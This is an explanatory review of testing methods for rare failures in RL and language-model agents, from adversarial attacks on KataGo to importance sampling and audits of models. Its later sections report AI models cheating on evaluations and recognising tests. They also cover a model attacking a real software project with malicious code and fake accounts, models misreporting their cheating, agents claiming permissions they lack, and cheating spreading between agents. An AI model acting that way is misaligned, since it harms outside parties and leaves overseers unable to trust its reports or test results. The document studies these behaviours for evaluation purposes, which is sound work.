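Summaries of KataGo's ordinary games would not have revealed its weakness. Professionals and enthusiasts had used the program since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weakness. Ordinary opponents don't play in the strange way needed to exploit it, so a reviewer could have studied thousands of strong games without seeing it.

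Adding the lost games to the recordings might not have been enough either. For most of such a game, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99%, often until one move before it lost the ring. Because it made the crucial mistakes while that estimate was still high, a selection rule based on its estimates might leave them out, just as HIGHLIGHTS would leave out the pedestrian.

### Why blocking one attack is not enough

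KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of the program's training games from positions that contained the trap. The original adversary then won none of 50 games against one version of the improved program. After the adversary was trained further, it won 47% of games against the same network, using a slightly different form of the trap.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of this defence and two other defences. In one, an attacker and a defender took turns training against each other for nine rounds. The other replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, in case the old design caused the weakness. New attacks beat all three defences.

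| Defended program | Positions it examines per move | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of training | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds of training | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

Each row describes a separate attacker. Most used some form of the ring trap, but the one that won 91% of its games used a new trick that gets the program to give away two stones needlessly. The defences did make attacks harder. For example, the attacker that won 81% of its games after the nine rounds won only 4% when the program examined 4,096 positions per move.

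Tseng and colleagues found it fairly easy to defend against any fixed attack. If a reviewer checks a repair by watching clips of the agent facing the old attack again, the clips would correctly show the agent winning, but a slightly altered attack could still beat it. To test the repair, someone has to train a new attacker against the repaired agent. If the new attacker fails, that is some evidence of robustness, but the strength of that evidence depends on how much effort went into the attack.

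Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, and many deployed agents face no deliberate opponent. But the results show that an agent can perform excellently on average and still have a weakness that a person could learn to exploit.

### Predicting behaviour in changed scenes

Robotics researchers have recently begun to create changed conditions artificially. The method in *Predictive Red Teaming* (2025) edits images of a robot's surroundings and uses anomaly detection to predict how much each change will harm performance. For example, it correctly predicted that changing the table's height would do more harm than a distracting person nearby.

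Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, go further and simulate what the robot does next. They adapted Google DeepMind's video generator to predict what the robot's cameras would see, given an image of a scene and a series of robot movements. They first use an image editor to change the scene, for instance by adding a soft toy or an object the robot has never handled. The robot's policy, which learned by imitating people, then acts in the generated video.

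The researchers checked their predictions with more than 1,600 real trials. For their best policy, the simulator predicted that adding extra objects would harm performance least, changing the background would harm it more, and replacing the object to be handled with an unfamiliar one would harm it most. Real trials supported this ranking, and the correlation between predicted and actual success rates was 0.86. But the predicted rates were too low, so the method can help compare policies or conditions but can't yet accurately predict how often a robot will fail.

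The videos also showed how the robot failed. When told to put a pink brush in a bowl, it reached for a more familiar banana. In scenes designed to test safety, the gripper touched a person's hand after the robot was told "Quick, grab the red block!", and the robot closed a laptop with scissors still on it. The researchers recreated these scenes with real props and saw the same unsafe behaviour.

A reviewer could learn more from clips like these than from another selection of successful training runs, provided someone repeats any failure on a real robot. The video model sometimes makes objects appear from nowhere, so a failure in a clip may come from the video model rather than the robot. A clip with no failure is even weaker evidence, because each clip lasts only eight seconds and covers only the changes someone chose to make.

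## Which methods find or bound rare failures, and can they feed an explanation?

In *adversarial evaluation*, a tester starts the agent in situations where it seems most likely to fail, rather than waiting for a rare failure to turn up. These situations are hard to identify because an agent that rarely fails provides few examples to learn from. Uesato and colleagues therefore learned from earlier, weaker versions of the same agent, which fail far more often.

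### Learning from the failures of weaker versions

Their method uses records that training produces anyway:

1. During training, record how each episode started (for a racing car, the shape of the track), which version of the agent was playing and whether it failed.
2. Train a network, the *failure predictor*, to estimate the chance of failure from the starting conditions and the version.
3. Draw many starting conditions at random and pick the one with the highest predicted chance of failure for the final agent.
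4. Run the final agent from there. If it doesn't fail, return to step 3.

The predictor can score thousands of starting conditions in the time the simulator takes to run a few episodes. Drawing a new random set each time also prevents the search from repeatedly choosing one start that the predictor wrongly rates as dangerous.

Uesato and colleagues tested five agents in a racing simulator, where failure meant hitting a wall, and five versions of the simulated humanoid, where failure meant falling over. The table gives the median and range, across agents, of the expected number of episodes before the first failure.

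| Task | Random starts | Starts chosen with the predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 (200–2,700) | 5 (3–11) |
| Humanoid | 110,000 (60,000–180,000) | 33 (19–56) |

For the median humanoid, random testing would take 77 hours to find a fall. The guided search took six minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor. A simpler method, which tests the final agent from starts where an earlier version had failed, needed about 10,000 episodes. For one humanoid it never found a failure, because the agent had learned to handle all those starts, though it could still fall from others.

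The predictor learns from what happened in each episode, not from the agent's Q-values, so it can detect dangers that HIGHLIGHTS misses when those values are wrong. If earlier versions of the driving agent had hit pedestrians, the predictor could learn that pedestrians are dangerous even though the final agent rates them as harmless.

### From a search to a failure rate

An agent that fails after 33 carefully chosen episodes doesn't fail in one episode out of 33. To recover the true rate, Uesato and colleagues use *importance sampling*, which gives each failure a weight that corrects for how the tester chose it:

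weight = *p*(*x*) ÷ *q*(*x*)

estimated failure rate = (sum of the weights of the failed runs) ÷ (number of runs)

Here *p*(*x*) is the probability that the starting condition *x* comes up in normal use, and *q*(*x*) is the probability that the tester picks it.

Suppose a car ahead brakes hard in one episode out of 100, and the driving agent crashes in a tenth of those episodes and in no others. Its true failure rate is 0.1%, so 1,000 ordinary runs would contain one crash on average. A tester who makes the car brake in half of the 1,000 runs will see about 50 crashes. The tester weights each crash by 0.01 ÷ 0.5, or 0.02, so the estimated failure rate is 50 × 0.02 ÷ 1,000, which is again 0.1%. This estimate varies much less from test to test because it rests on about 50 crashes instead of one.

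The estimate is *unbiased*, meaning its average over many repetitions equals the true rate. This holds however bad the predictor is, as long as the tester has some chance of picking every start from which the agent can fail. A good predictor only makes the estimate less variable. Uesato and colleagues prove that the estimate varies least when the tester picks starts in proportion to *p*(*x*) × √*f*(*x*), where *f*(*x*) is the true chance of failure from *x*, and they use the predictor's estimate in place of *f*.

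In driving, importance sampling needed 750 episodes for a 95% chance of estimating the failure rate to within a factor of three of its true value, while ordinary testing needed 11,000. For the humanoid, importance sampling needed 15,000 episodes and ordinary testing needed 510,000. Even with the predictor, estimating the humanoid's failure rate took hundreds of times as many episodes as finding one fall, because a good estimate has to cover every important kind of fall.

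The same estimates can rank agents. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of the humanoid from different points in training. Ordinary testing produced no failures in 36 of them, so it couldn't rank those 36. With the guided estimates, the researchers quickly identified the weak versions and selected one more than three times as reliable as the one chosen by ordinary testing.

### How an unbiased estimate can still mislead

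An estimate that is right on average can still be too low in almost every test. Suppose a pedestrian steps into the road in one episode out of 1,000, and the driving agent always hits the pedestrian. Other failures occur in another 0.1% of episodes, so the true failure rate is 0.2%. If the predictor has not learned about pedestrians, the tester might pick a start that leads to one only once in 100,000 runs. In 99% of tests with 1,000 runs, no pedestrian appears and the estimate is about 0.1%, half the true rate. In the remaining 1%, a single collision with a weight of 100 raises the estimate to about 10%. These results average out to the true rate, but a developer runs the test once and will almost certainly get the low figure.

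A common safeguard is to take some of the starts from normal use. If the tester takes a tenth of them that way, no weight can exceed 10. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) uses this limit to bound the failure probability statistically, not just estimate it, and *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) applies the same mixture to language models with very low error rates. The mixture limits the weights, but a test of 1,000 runs would still have only about a 10% chance of including the pedestrian.

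Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that their approach depends on earlier versions of the agent failing in ways related to the final agent's failures. This is plausible for a humanoid that gradually learns to balance, but less so for the highway driver, which learned late in training to speed up and began to collide more often. A predictor trained mostly on the driver's slower versions might direct the search for crashes to the wrong situations.

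*DreamTest* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how far training records differ from the final agent's behaviour. It put three final agents back into situations that earlier versions had faced, and the outcome changed in 2.0% of cases for a parking agent, 7.9% for a humanoid and 10.0% for a small self-driving car. The percentages are low partly because most situations were successes both times. More than half of the parking agent's recorded failures did not recur. For the car, 227 failures became passes and 291 passes became failures. Some of these changes may be due to chance, since the study ran each situation only once. Even so, a reviewer who shows clips of failures from training should first check that the final agent still fails in the same way.

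### What has extended the method since 2018

Several teams have built on Uesato and colleagues' predictor. According to Xu and colleagues, INDAGO turned it into a search that gradually alters situations to make failure more likely. Their own system, DreamTest, learns a *world model* from the step-by-step records of training as well as the outcomes. This model is a network that predicts how the agent and its surroundings will change from one step to the next. DreamTest uses it to predict how a new situation would unfold and estimate whether the agent would fail, before anyone runs the real simulator.

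Each method could propose 50 situations to run in the simulator. With its best search settings, DreamTest found an average of 14.5 new failures for the parking agent, 21.5 for the humanoid and 12.2 for the car. The strongest competing predictors found 11.2, 17.6 and 6.8, though the difference for the humanoid wasn't statistically significant. Random testing found fewer than one for the parking agent and the car and at most four for the humanoid. These agents failed in between 1.4% and 12.8% of the test situations, so the results are weak evidence of how well these methods would find failures as rare as one in 100,000. DreamTest's scores only rank situations and don't estimate how often the agent fails.

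*Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation* (2025) reduces the dependence on other agents' failures. It trains a predictor on a substitute agent, then keeps correcting it with test results from the real one. In *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*, He, Tian and colleagues (2026) train their predictor on the current agent's own runs and use it to choose situations for further training. This cut failure rates by 59–67% across their tests of walking and object handling. They also warn that training on hard cases can worsen performance on ordinary ones. In a small classification experiment, training on more varied hard cases and less varied ordinary ones raised accuracy on unfamiliar hard cases from 45.4% to 77.2%, but lowered it on ordinary cases from 92.4% to 70.8%. A developer who repairs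 an agent this way therefore has to repeat the ordinary tests too.

Uesato and colleagues' tester controls only how an episode starts. In *adaptive stress testing*, an opponent also interferes during the episode, for example by adding sensor errors or changing another vehicle's path. The opponent is a reinforcement-learning agent rewarded for causing a failure through events that are as likely as possible. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) describes an early use of the method to look for the most likely ways that a prototype aircraft collision-avoidance system could let two planes collide. Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024), in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, combine interference during the episode with importance sampling to estimate a failure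 rate. They report more accurate estimates than standard methods gave on four systems.

A search for the single most likely failure may keep finding the same one. *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2024) instead trains a generative model to produce the whole range of failures. For almost flawless agents, *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) starts with the hardest tasks and spreads its tests out, on the assumption that failures lie in connected regions. That assumption would be wrong for a fault triggered by one exact combination of conditions.

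*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) also applies importance sampling to language models. The method changes a model's weights so that it produces a rare output more often, then corrects the estimate for that change. For events rarer than one in ten million, 95% of repeated estimates were off by no more than a factor of about 16 on average. These estimates are rough, but they can distinguish a risk of one in a thousand from one in a billion.

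### Testing the states where decisions matter

None of these searches can show that an agent is safe in untested situations. *Formal verification* can, because it proves that a system obeys a rule throughout a defined set of situations. *Test Where Decisions Matter* (Pranger, Chockler and colleagues, 2024) combines verification with testing, so it needs to look up the agent's action in only some of the states.

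Their method, *importance-driven testing*, starts with a model of the environment that lists every state and the probability of each outcome of each action. It also needs a safety rule and a threshold, such as a 95% chance of never colliding. The algorithm then repeats these steps:

1. For every state, calculate the highest and lowest chance of staying safe that any policy could have, given the agent's decisions discovered so far.
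2. If the lowest chance meets the threshold, mark the state as safe. If the highest chance falls short of it, mark the state as unsafe.
3. Rank the states by how much the choice of action matters: importance = (best-case safety after the best action) − (best-case safety after the worst action).
4. Look up what the agent does in the highest-ranked states.
5. Delete every other action from the model in those states, and return to step 1.

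The algorithm stops when the best and worst cases are almost equal everywhere. Even before then, a state marked safe is safe even if the agent does the worst possible thing in every state the algorithm hasn't checked.

Suppose a car is 10 metres from a pedestrian, and braking always avoids a collision while keeping speed always causes one. The importance of this state is 1 − 0, or 1, whatever the agent has learned about pedestrians. At 20 metres the importance is 0, because a car that keeps its speed can still brake at 10 metres. The algorithm therefore checks the 10-metre state first and finds that the agent keeps its speed. It then removes braking as an option in that state, so the state's best case drops to 0. Keeping speed at 20 metres now always leads to a collision, so the importance of the 20-metre state rises to 1 and the algorithm checks it next. The search spreads backwards from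 each danger until it reaches states where the agent acts safely.

Pranger and colleagues calculate importance from the model, whereas HIGHLIGHTS uses the agent's own estimates. Their method therefore puts the pedestrian, which HIGHLIGHTS would leave out, at the top of the list.

The first test of the method used a grid of 49 squares, where the agent can face in four directions, giving 196 states. The agent has to reach a goal without touching lava, and the squares around the lava are slippery. The safety rule allowed no chance of entering the lava. The algorithm checked up to ten states per round, and after five rounds and 33 checks it had classified 145 states as safe and 51 as unsafe. Checking states in random order required checking almost all of them to reach the same result.

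The algorithm needed so few checks because most of the agent's decisions can't lead straight into lava. Once it has confirmed that the agent turns away at the slippery edge, it doesn't have to check how the agent moves elsewhere.

This agent always started from the same position in training. A second agent, trained from random starting positions, was safe in every state where safety was possible, and the algorithm proved this in only one round. The first agent may seldom or never reach its 51 unsafe states from its usual start, so they don't imply that it fails in 26% of its runs.

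### Larger tests and the price of the guarantee

Pranger and colleagues also tested policies for a drone flying between buildings in gusty wind. The task had 25,517 states and required a 95% chance of avoiding a collision. They tested one policy for each of five wind settings. In the three calmest settings, the policies were safe wherever safety was possible. In the two windiest, they were unsafe in 15 and 775 states where a better policy would have been safe, although their designers had built them specifically for safety.

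The largest experiment used a skiing game with about 2.2 million states. To save time, the researchers grouped similar important states and tested only 20% of each group. If the skier crashed in any of a group's tests, they marked the whole group as unsafe. Otherwise, they marked it as safe. With groups of about 25 states, this reduced the number of tests up to fivefold.

Because Pranger and colleagues test only a sample of states from each group, their method no longer guarantees finding every unsafe state. If a group of 25 contains one unsafe state and the tester tries five at random, there is an 80% chance of missing it and marking all 25 as safe. They acknowledge that grouping can hide unsafe behaviour. The results depend on the agent acting similarly in similar states, which a neural network may not do.

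Even without grouping, the proof covers only the model, as with Rieder and colleagues' shield. Such models also grow quickly, since adding a vehicle with 50 possible positions and 50 possible speeds multiplies the number of states by 2,500. The method also requires a deterministic policy, one that always takes the same action in the same state, so it can't yet test an agent that acts partly at random.

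The table compares these methods with a summary made of clips.

| Method | Access needed | Claim it can support | Main way of being wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clip summary | Recordings, and often the agent's Q-values | A flaw exists, or one agent is better than another | The recordings or the selected clips omit the failure |
| Adversarial search | A simulator with adjustable conditions and a definition of failure | A flaw exists | The search misses a kind of failure, and the reviewer takes this as evidence of safety |
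| Importance sampling | The same, plus the probability of each situation in use | Failures occur at about a stated rate, or one agent fails less often than another | The tester rarely picks a situation that causes many of the failures |
| Model-based verification | A complete model of the environment and the agent's action in chosen states | The agent obeys a safety rule throughout a defined set of states | The model differs from the real environment |

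All the methods except the clip summary need someone to define failure in advance. A program that counts crashes, for example, would miss Waymo's school-bus fault, but a person watching clips might notice it. This is a reason to keep summaries even when stronger tests are available.

### Turning found failures into an explanation

The results of these tests can become a global explanation. Pranger and colleagues' algorithm produces a map of where the agent is safe and unsafe. Their maps of the skiing game show that the agent avoids every obstacle unless it starts too close to one. Each map is quick to read but covers only one speed and one angle of the skis. With six speeds and eight angles, the full explanation would have 48 maps, and an explanation of a driving agent would need far more.

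When there are too many states to map, a reviewer can group the failures by what happened in them. Xu and colleagues do this by comparing recordings of the failures, using the self-driving car's distance from the middle of the road and the height of the humanoid's torso. Grouping helps because a search can find the same fault many times. In one DreamTest setting, an average of 33 of the 37 failures per run were exact repeats of failures already in the training records. The groups are only a rough guide to causes, since one fault can make a car leave the road in several ways. Xu and colleagues leave turning imagined episodes into readable failure reports for future work.

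A summary could then show one clip from each group, even if no failure occurred in ordinary runs. But people in Menkes and colleagues' pilot study tended to judge agents by whether they collided, so a viewer who sees five collisions may conclude that the agent is hopeless. Each clip therefore needs a caption on how the tester found the failure and how often it is likely to occur in use. Importance sampling can estimate that frequency. In the example of the braking car, the agent crashed in 5% of the test runs but would crash in only 0.1% of ordinary ones.

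A language model could write the captions, but it may describe what usually goes wrong in a task instead of what went wrong in the clip. Suntharamoorthy, Betten and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Explain or Remember?*, tested this by asking three language models to explain 91 failures from two well-known practice tasks, a frozen lake with holes and the game Lunar Lander. For Lunar Lander, they then removed the game's name and reversed the order of the measurements. The explanations from DeepSeek-R1 improved, while those from GPT-5 and Llama 3.2 were scored as less correct but more concise and helpful, so a reader might not have noticed that they had become less accurate. GPT-5 did the scoring and may have favoured its own answers, though one of the researchers checked the scores by hand.

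### Adding risk to a graph of the agent's behaviour

*xSRL* (Shefin, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) adds safety information to a policy graph. Two trained networks predict, for each action, how much reward the agent will earn and how likely it is to break a safety rule. Each group of states in the graph is labelled with a description in words and the average predicted reward and risk.

A developer can use the graph to attack the agent. A program finds the states with the highest predicted risk and makes the agent take harmful actions there. The developer compares the graphs from before and after the attack, then adds a shield that hands control to a separate safety policy when the risk is too high. In a simulated navigation task, forcing harmful actions in half of the risky states reduced the agent's safety by about 72%, and the shield restored much of it. The attack shows where a wrong action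 would do the most harm, but it doesn't show that the agent would ever choose that action itself, because an outside program chose it.

The graphs were not very faithful. They correctly gave the agent's action 63.4% of the time in normal conditions, 42.8% under attack and between 31.7% and 34.3% after the repairs. Averaging risk across the states in a group can also hide a rare danger. A group with 99 states of no risk and one of certain failure would show a risk of 1%.

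In a study with 270 people, participants answered questions about what an agent would do, why, and whether it would succeed. For agents under attack without a repair, participants were right 60.4% of the time whether or not their graph included risk estimates. For repaired agents, they were right 77.4% of the time with the estimates and 73.7% without. When participants chose the safer of two agents, 81% chose correctly with the estimates and 84% without, averaged over three kinds of repair. They had already watched videos of the unrepaired agent failing and the repaired one succeeding, so many could have answered from the videos. The study gives little reason to think that risk estimates help people find a fault they don't already know about.

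### Tracing a decision to past accidents

In *D'BEAST*, Irfan, Khatim and Arief (2026) explain a driving agent's behaviour by the accidents and near-accidents it had in training. Their agent is simple enough to keep its Q-values in a table instead of a neural network. They saved every update to this table, so they could repeat the training exactly and leave out chosen events.

The researchers compared the original agent with two altered ones. One skipped all the bad experiences from the last part of training, such as leaving the road or failing to yield to a pedestrian. The other kept those experiences but not the penalties for them. On a 232-metre loop with four junctions, a parked vehicle and a pedestrian, the original agent reached the goal from 33 of 40 starting positions, while the altered agents never reached it. Part of this difference may reflect how much training the researchers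 removed, since the bad experiences made up 22% of the updates and they didn't try removing the same number of ordinary experiences.

The researchers then looked at 47 decisions shortly before an altered agent failed, where the original agent would have acted differently. In 46 of them, removing or neutralising a small group of bad experiences was enough to make the original agent choose the failing action. In 25 of those, one experience was enough. For example, the agent steered left and braked at one point because, in training episode 435, it had accelerated straight ahead there and left the road.

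If an explanation like this traces the agent's caution at a junction to one accident in training, a developer can test whether the agent is as cautious at similar junctions where it never had an accident. The evidence comes from a single training run, and for a neural network developers could only approximate the effect of removing an experience. The log also records only dangers that arose in training, so the method could explain why an agent brakes at a crossing but not why it drives on when someone steps out elsewhere.

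## Do global explanations work for language-model agents?

A language-model agent reads a task and a record of what has happened so far, then writes its next step, which may be a command, a message or a request to another program. Developers first train the model to predict text and then use reinforcement learning to reward it for completing tasks. The state is everything the model has read and written so far, and the action is the next piece of text it writes.

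Most methods for explaining a highway-driving agent need something that isn't available for language-model agents. HIGHLIGHTS needs Q-values, which language models usually don't provide. A decision tree needs a fixed list of features, but text can be about anything. Importance sampling needs to know how likely each situation is in use, and no simulator reproduces the range of work that users will give the agent. Unlike a driving policy, a language model can also answer questions about its own conduct and can sometimes recognise when it is being tested.

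### System cards as summaries of behaviour

The closest equivalent of a policy summary for these agents is part of the *system card*, a document that an AI company publishes with a new model. A card usually describes both the model's abilities and how it tends to behave, such as how often it cheats or exceeds its instructions. Someone deciding whether to use the model reads these descriptions of behaviour instead of watching clips of the agent acting.

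A correct figure in a card can still mislead. According to Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, the card for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reported almost perfect results on a set of hacking exercises, with no check for cheating. Kouremetis gave 22 models 23 hacking tasks and audited every recording. The models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average, but only 26.1% without cheating, for example by looking up a published solution. Readers of the card cannot tell how many of Opus 4.6's passes were genuine.

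General statements about an agent's behaviour often come from automated searches of transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a July 2026 search of about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests. It found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems, but missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Claude reviewed those and found the four known incidents again, but no others as severe.

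With so many recordings, the main risk is now that a failure is in them but nobody notices it. A scan that misses half of all incidents would still have a 6% chance (0.5⁴) of finding all four. The earlier search had also found three of the four, so they may be easier to find than any that remain. The conclusion covers only past transcripts, most of which come from tests and training.

### From 100 scenarios to a statement about conduct

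An automated audit creates situations instead of searching old recordings for them. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, ran one after an incident in July 2026. It had given Claude Mythos 5, another Anthropic model, a hacking challenge on a simulated network, with internet access switched on. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. This was a *supply-chain attack*, one that reaches its target through software the target relies on, and it did no real-world harm.

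To find out whether the behaviour was a one-off, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested eight models:

1. An automated pipeline wrote 100 scenarios, each with a hacking challenge and a target that the model had permission to attack.
2. The model under test received a summary of earlier failed attempts. Agents on long tasks often work from such summaries because their full history no longer fits in the model's input.
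3. Another model, Claude Opus 5, ran the scenario using an auditing tool called Petri. The whole environment was simulated, so no command reached the real internet.
4. The researchers recorded how far each run went through five stages, from investigating an outsider to trying to deliver malicious code to them.
5. They calculated the share of runs that reached each stage and analysed the models' written reasoning to see why other runs had stopped short.

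| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given for not attacking |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
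| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Järviniemi and colleagues report that most of the models sometimes attempt such attacks, and that Mythos 5 does so most often. The audit supports both claims for these scenarios. It doesn't show how often Mythos 5 would attack someone in ordinary use, because every scenario was a hacking challenge in which earlier attempts had failed. The researchers say they have no evidence on how far the findings extend to other situations.

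In the last two rows, neither GPT-5.5 nor Opus 5.5 ever tried to deliver malicious code, but GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it met or expected practical obstacles, so it might attack where the attack is easier. A summary that gave only the two rates would make the models look equally safe.

### When the agent recognises the test

Opus 5.5's clean record is also hard to interpret. Järviniemi and colleagues found that the newer Anthropic models, which rarely or never attacked, were much more likely than Mythos 5 to suspect that someone was testing their conduct. Mythos 5 raised this suspicion in its reasoning in only 2% of runs. So the researchers can't say whether the newer models are better behaved or just better at recognising tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about which explanation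 is right.

Suppose a model recognises 80% of the tests in an audit and never attacks in those, but attacks in 10% of the others. The audit will find an attack rate of 2%. If nothing in real use looks like a test, the true rate in real use is 10%, and running more tests of the same kind won't correct the error.

A reviewer could count only the runs in which the model's reasoning doesn't mention a test, but a model may recognise a test without writing so. When the researchers asked Mythos 5 afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified a test of its conduct 45% of the time. (The question itself may have prompted some of these answers.)

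Recognising a test can also make a model look worse than it is, because a model that concludes nothing around it is real may attack targets it would otherwise leave alone. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of runs that its command results were fabricated. Its 32% attack rate may therefore overstate how often it would attack on the real internet, although the attacks still broke the rules of the task.

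Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model has said that its surroundings are simulated. In the original incident, Mythos 5 said that the maintainer was simulated, and it was wrong. Good behaviour in a test that the model has recognised deserves less weight, because the transcripts will be the same whether the model always respects limits or does so only when it suspects it is being tested. The CoinRun agent's training levels likewise couldn't distinguish between two goals.

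### Asking the model about its own conduct

A reviewer can ask a language model whether it would consider an action acceptable. Järviniemi and colleagues compared the answers to such questions with what the models did. They returned to the point in the original incident where Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code, and added up to 16 pieces of information to the summary it was working from, suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. In some runs, the model then continued its task for up to 50 turns, with simulated responses to its commands. In others, the researchers asked it about the maintainer and the limits of the task.

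After about four additions, Mythos 5's output described an attack as harmful and out of scope more often than not. But even with all 16 additions, the model continued the attack in every run. The researchers then gave the summary a new section with an instruction not to attack, and the model still attacked in three of 25 runs. With a sample this small, the true rate could be from about 3% to 31%.

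Six of the seven models in this experiment, all except Opus 5.5, often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would harm real people. This gap between the models' answers and their behaviour depended partly on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models: Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

These questions were about harm and permission, so the answers weren't strictly predictions of what the model would do. But a reader who learned from a system card that Mythos 5 recognises such attacks as harmful would probably expect it not to carry them out. That reader would be using the answers as a kind of surrogate policy, and in these situations their fidelity to the model's behaviour is very poor.

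Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that training a model to behave well may carry over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks. They also suspect a form of motivated reasoning. Mythos 5 often concluded that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although human programmers who use such assistants have these files too. All the clearly invalid arguments they found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. The evidence for this explanation is indirect, because the researchers lack detailed information about how Anthropic trained the model.

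The models' written reasoning wasn't a reliable warning either. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the runs that ended in an attack contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems.

Models are also unreliable when they describe what they have already done. In July 2026, UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported cheating in all of the institute's capability tests. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 12.6% of test runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. When testers questioned them afterwards, models often failed to admit that they had cheated, and they described the cheating as wrong less than half the time.

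Some self-descriptions influence the agent's later actions. Chu (2026), in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, studied the notes that agents write for themselves when their history gets too long. In a set of new tasks, 0.1% of one small model's notes and 1.3% of another's claimed a permission that the agent didn't have. Chu then reran the tasks starting from such notes, with and without the false claims. Removing the claims cut runs with unauthorised actions from 24 to 7 out of 120, though the drop was smaller in a later set of tasks, from 17 to 11 out of 48. Errors like these are rare, but they could mislead a reviewer who relies on an agent's notes to learn what it was allowed to do.

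### What a rate over 25 scenarios leaves open

Independent tests do not rely on the model's own account or its developer's. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests. One test scores each model by its average rate of cheating on ordinary tasks over 25 scenarios. In *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, Faisal (2026) explains that the scenarios come from 11 environments and that each variant runs five times. In one scenario, an agent has to free up space in a shared file store, and one agent deleted a large file that another team was still using.

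GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating rate, 0.8%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest, 62.8%. A difference that large is good evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra cheats less in situations like these. Smaller differences are less certain. For example, Claude Opus 5.5's rate was 4.1%, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%.

Agents that behave very differently can have the same average. An agent that cheats in 4% of runs in every scenario scores 4%, and so does one that always cheats in a single scenario and never in the other 24. If a company's work resembled that single scenario, the second agent would cheat every time. Gray Swan publishes results for each environment, which helps readers distinguish these cases, but it keeps the test items private so that developers can't train models on them.

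Repeating a scenario gives a more precise estimate of the cheating rate in that scenario but adds little information about others. Suppose a model never cheats in any of the 25 scenarios. If they were a random sample of the work it will do, the 3/*n* bound from the section on rare failures would still allow for it to cheat reliably in up to about 12% of situations (11.3% by the exact formula). Scenarios within one environment probably resemble each other, so the effective sample may be closer to 11, which would raise the exact bound to 24%. These bounds also require a random sample, but researchers wrote the scenarios instead of drawing them from real use.

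The rate of cheating also depends on the prompt. In Kouremetis's study, an instruction not to cheat, a list of forbidden behaviour and a warning that cheating meant automatic failure cut the rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. However, anti-cheating instructions made cheating more common in four models.

Other agents can have an even larger effect. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with six models and 20,111 agents. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat. When the cheat was marked as accepted, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated too. In networks of 256 agents, the cheating rate was 44% among agents with a cheating neighbour and 2% among the rest. A model's low cheating rate when working alone is therefore weak evidence about how it will behave in a team.

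Someone also has to decide what counts as cheating. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, warns that testers usually rely on people or language models to spot it, and that both can be unreliable. Efroni instead plants opportunities to cheat, so that a program can detect when an agent takes one. The count is then more reliable for planted cheats, but it can't show how often an agent cheats in other ways.

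### Forecasting behaviour too rare to appear in tests

A developer may test a model on a thousand requests and then release it to users who send billions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict which behaviours will appear at the larger scale. They use the fact that a language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so the same request can produce a safe answer many times and a dangerous one occasionally. The *elicitation probability* of a request *x*, written *p*(*x*), is the chance that a single answer shows the unwanted behaviour.

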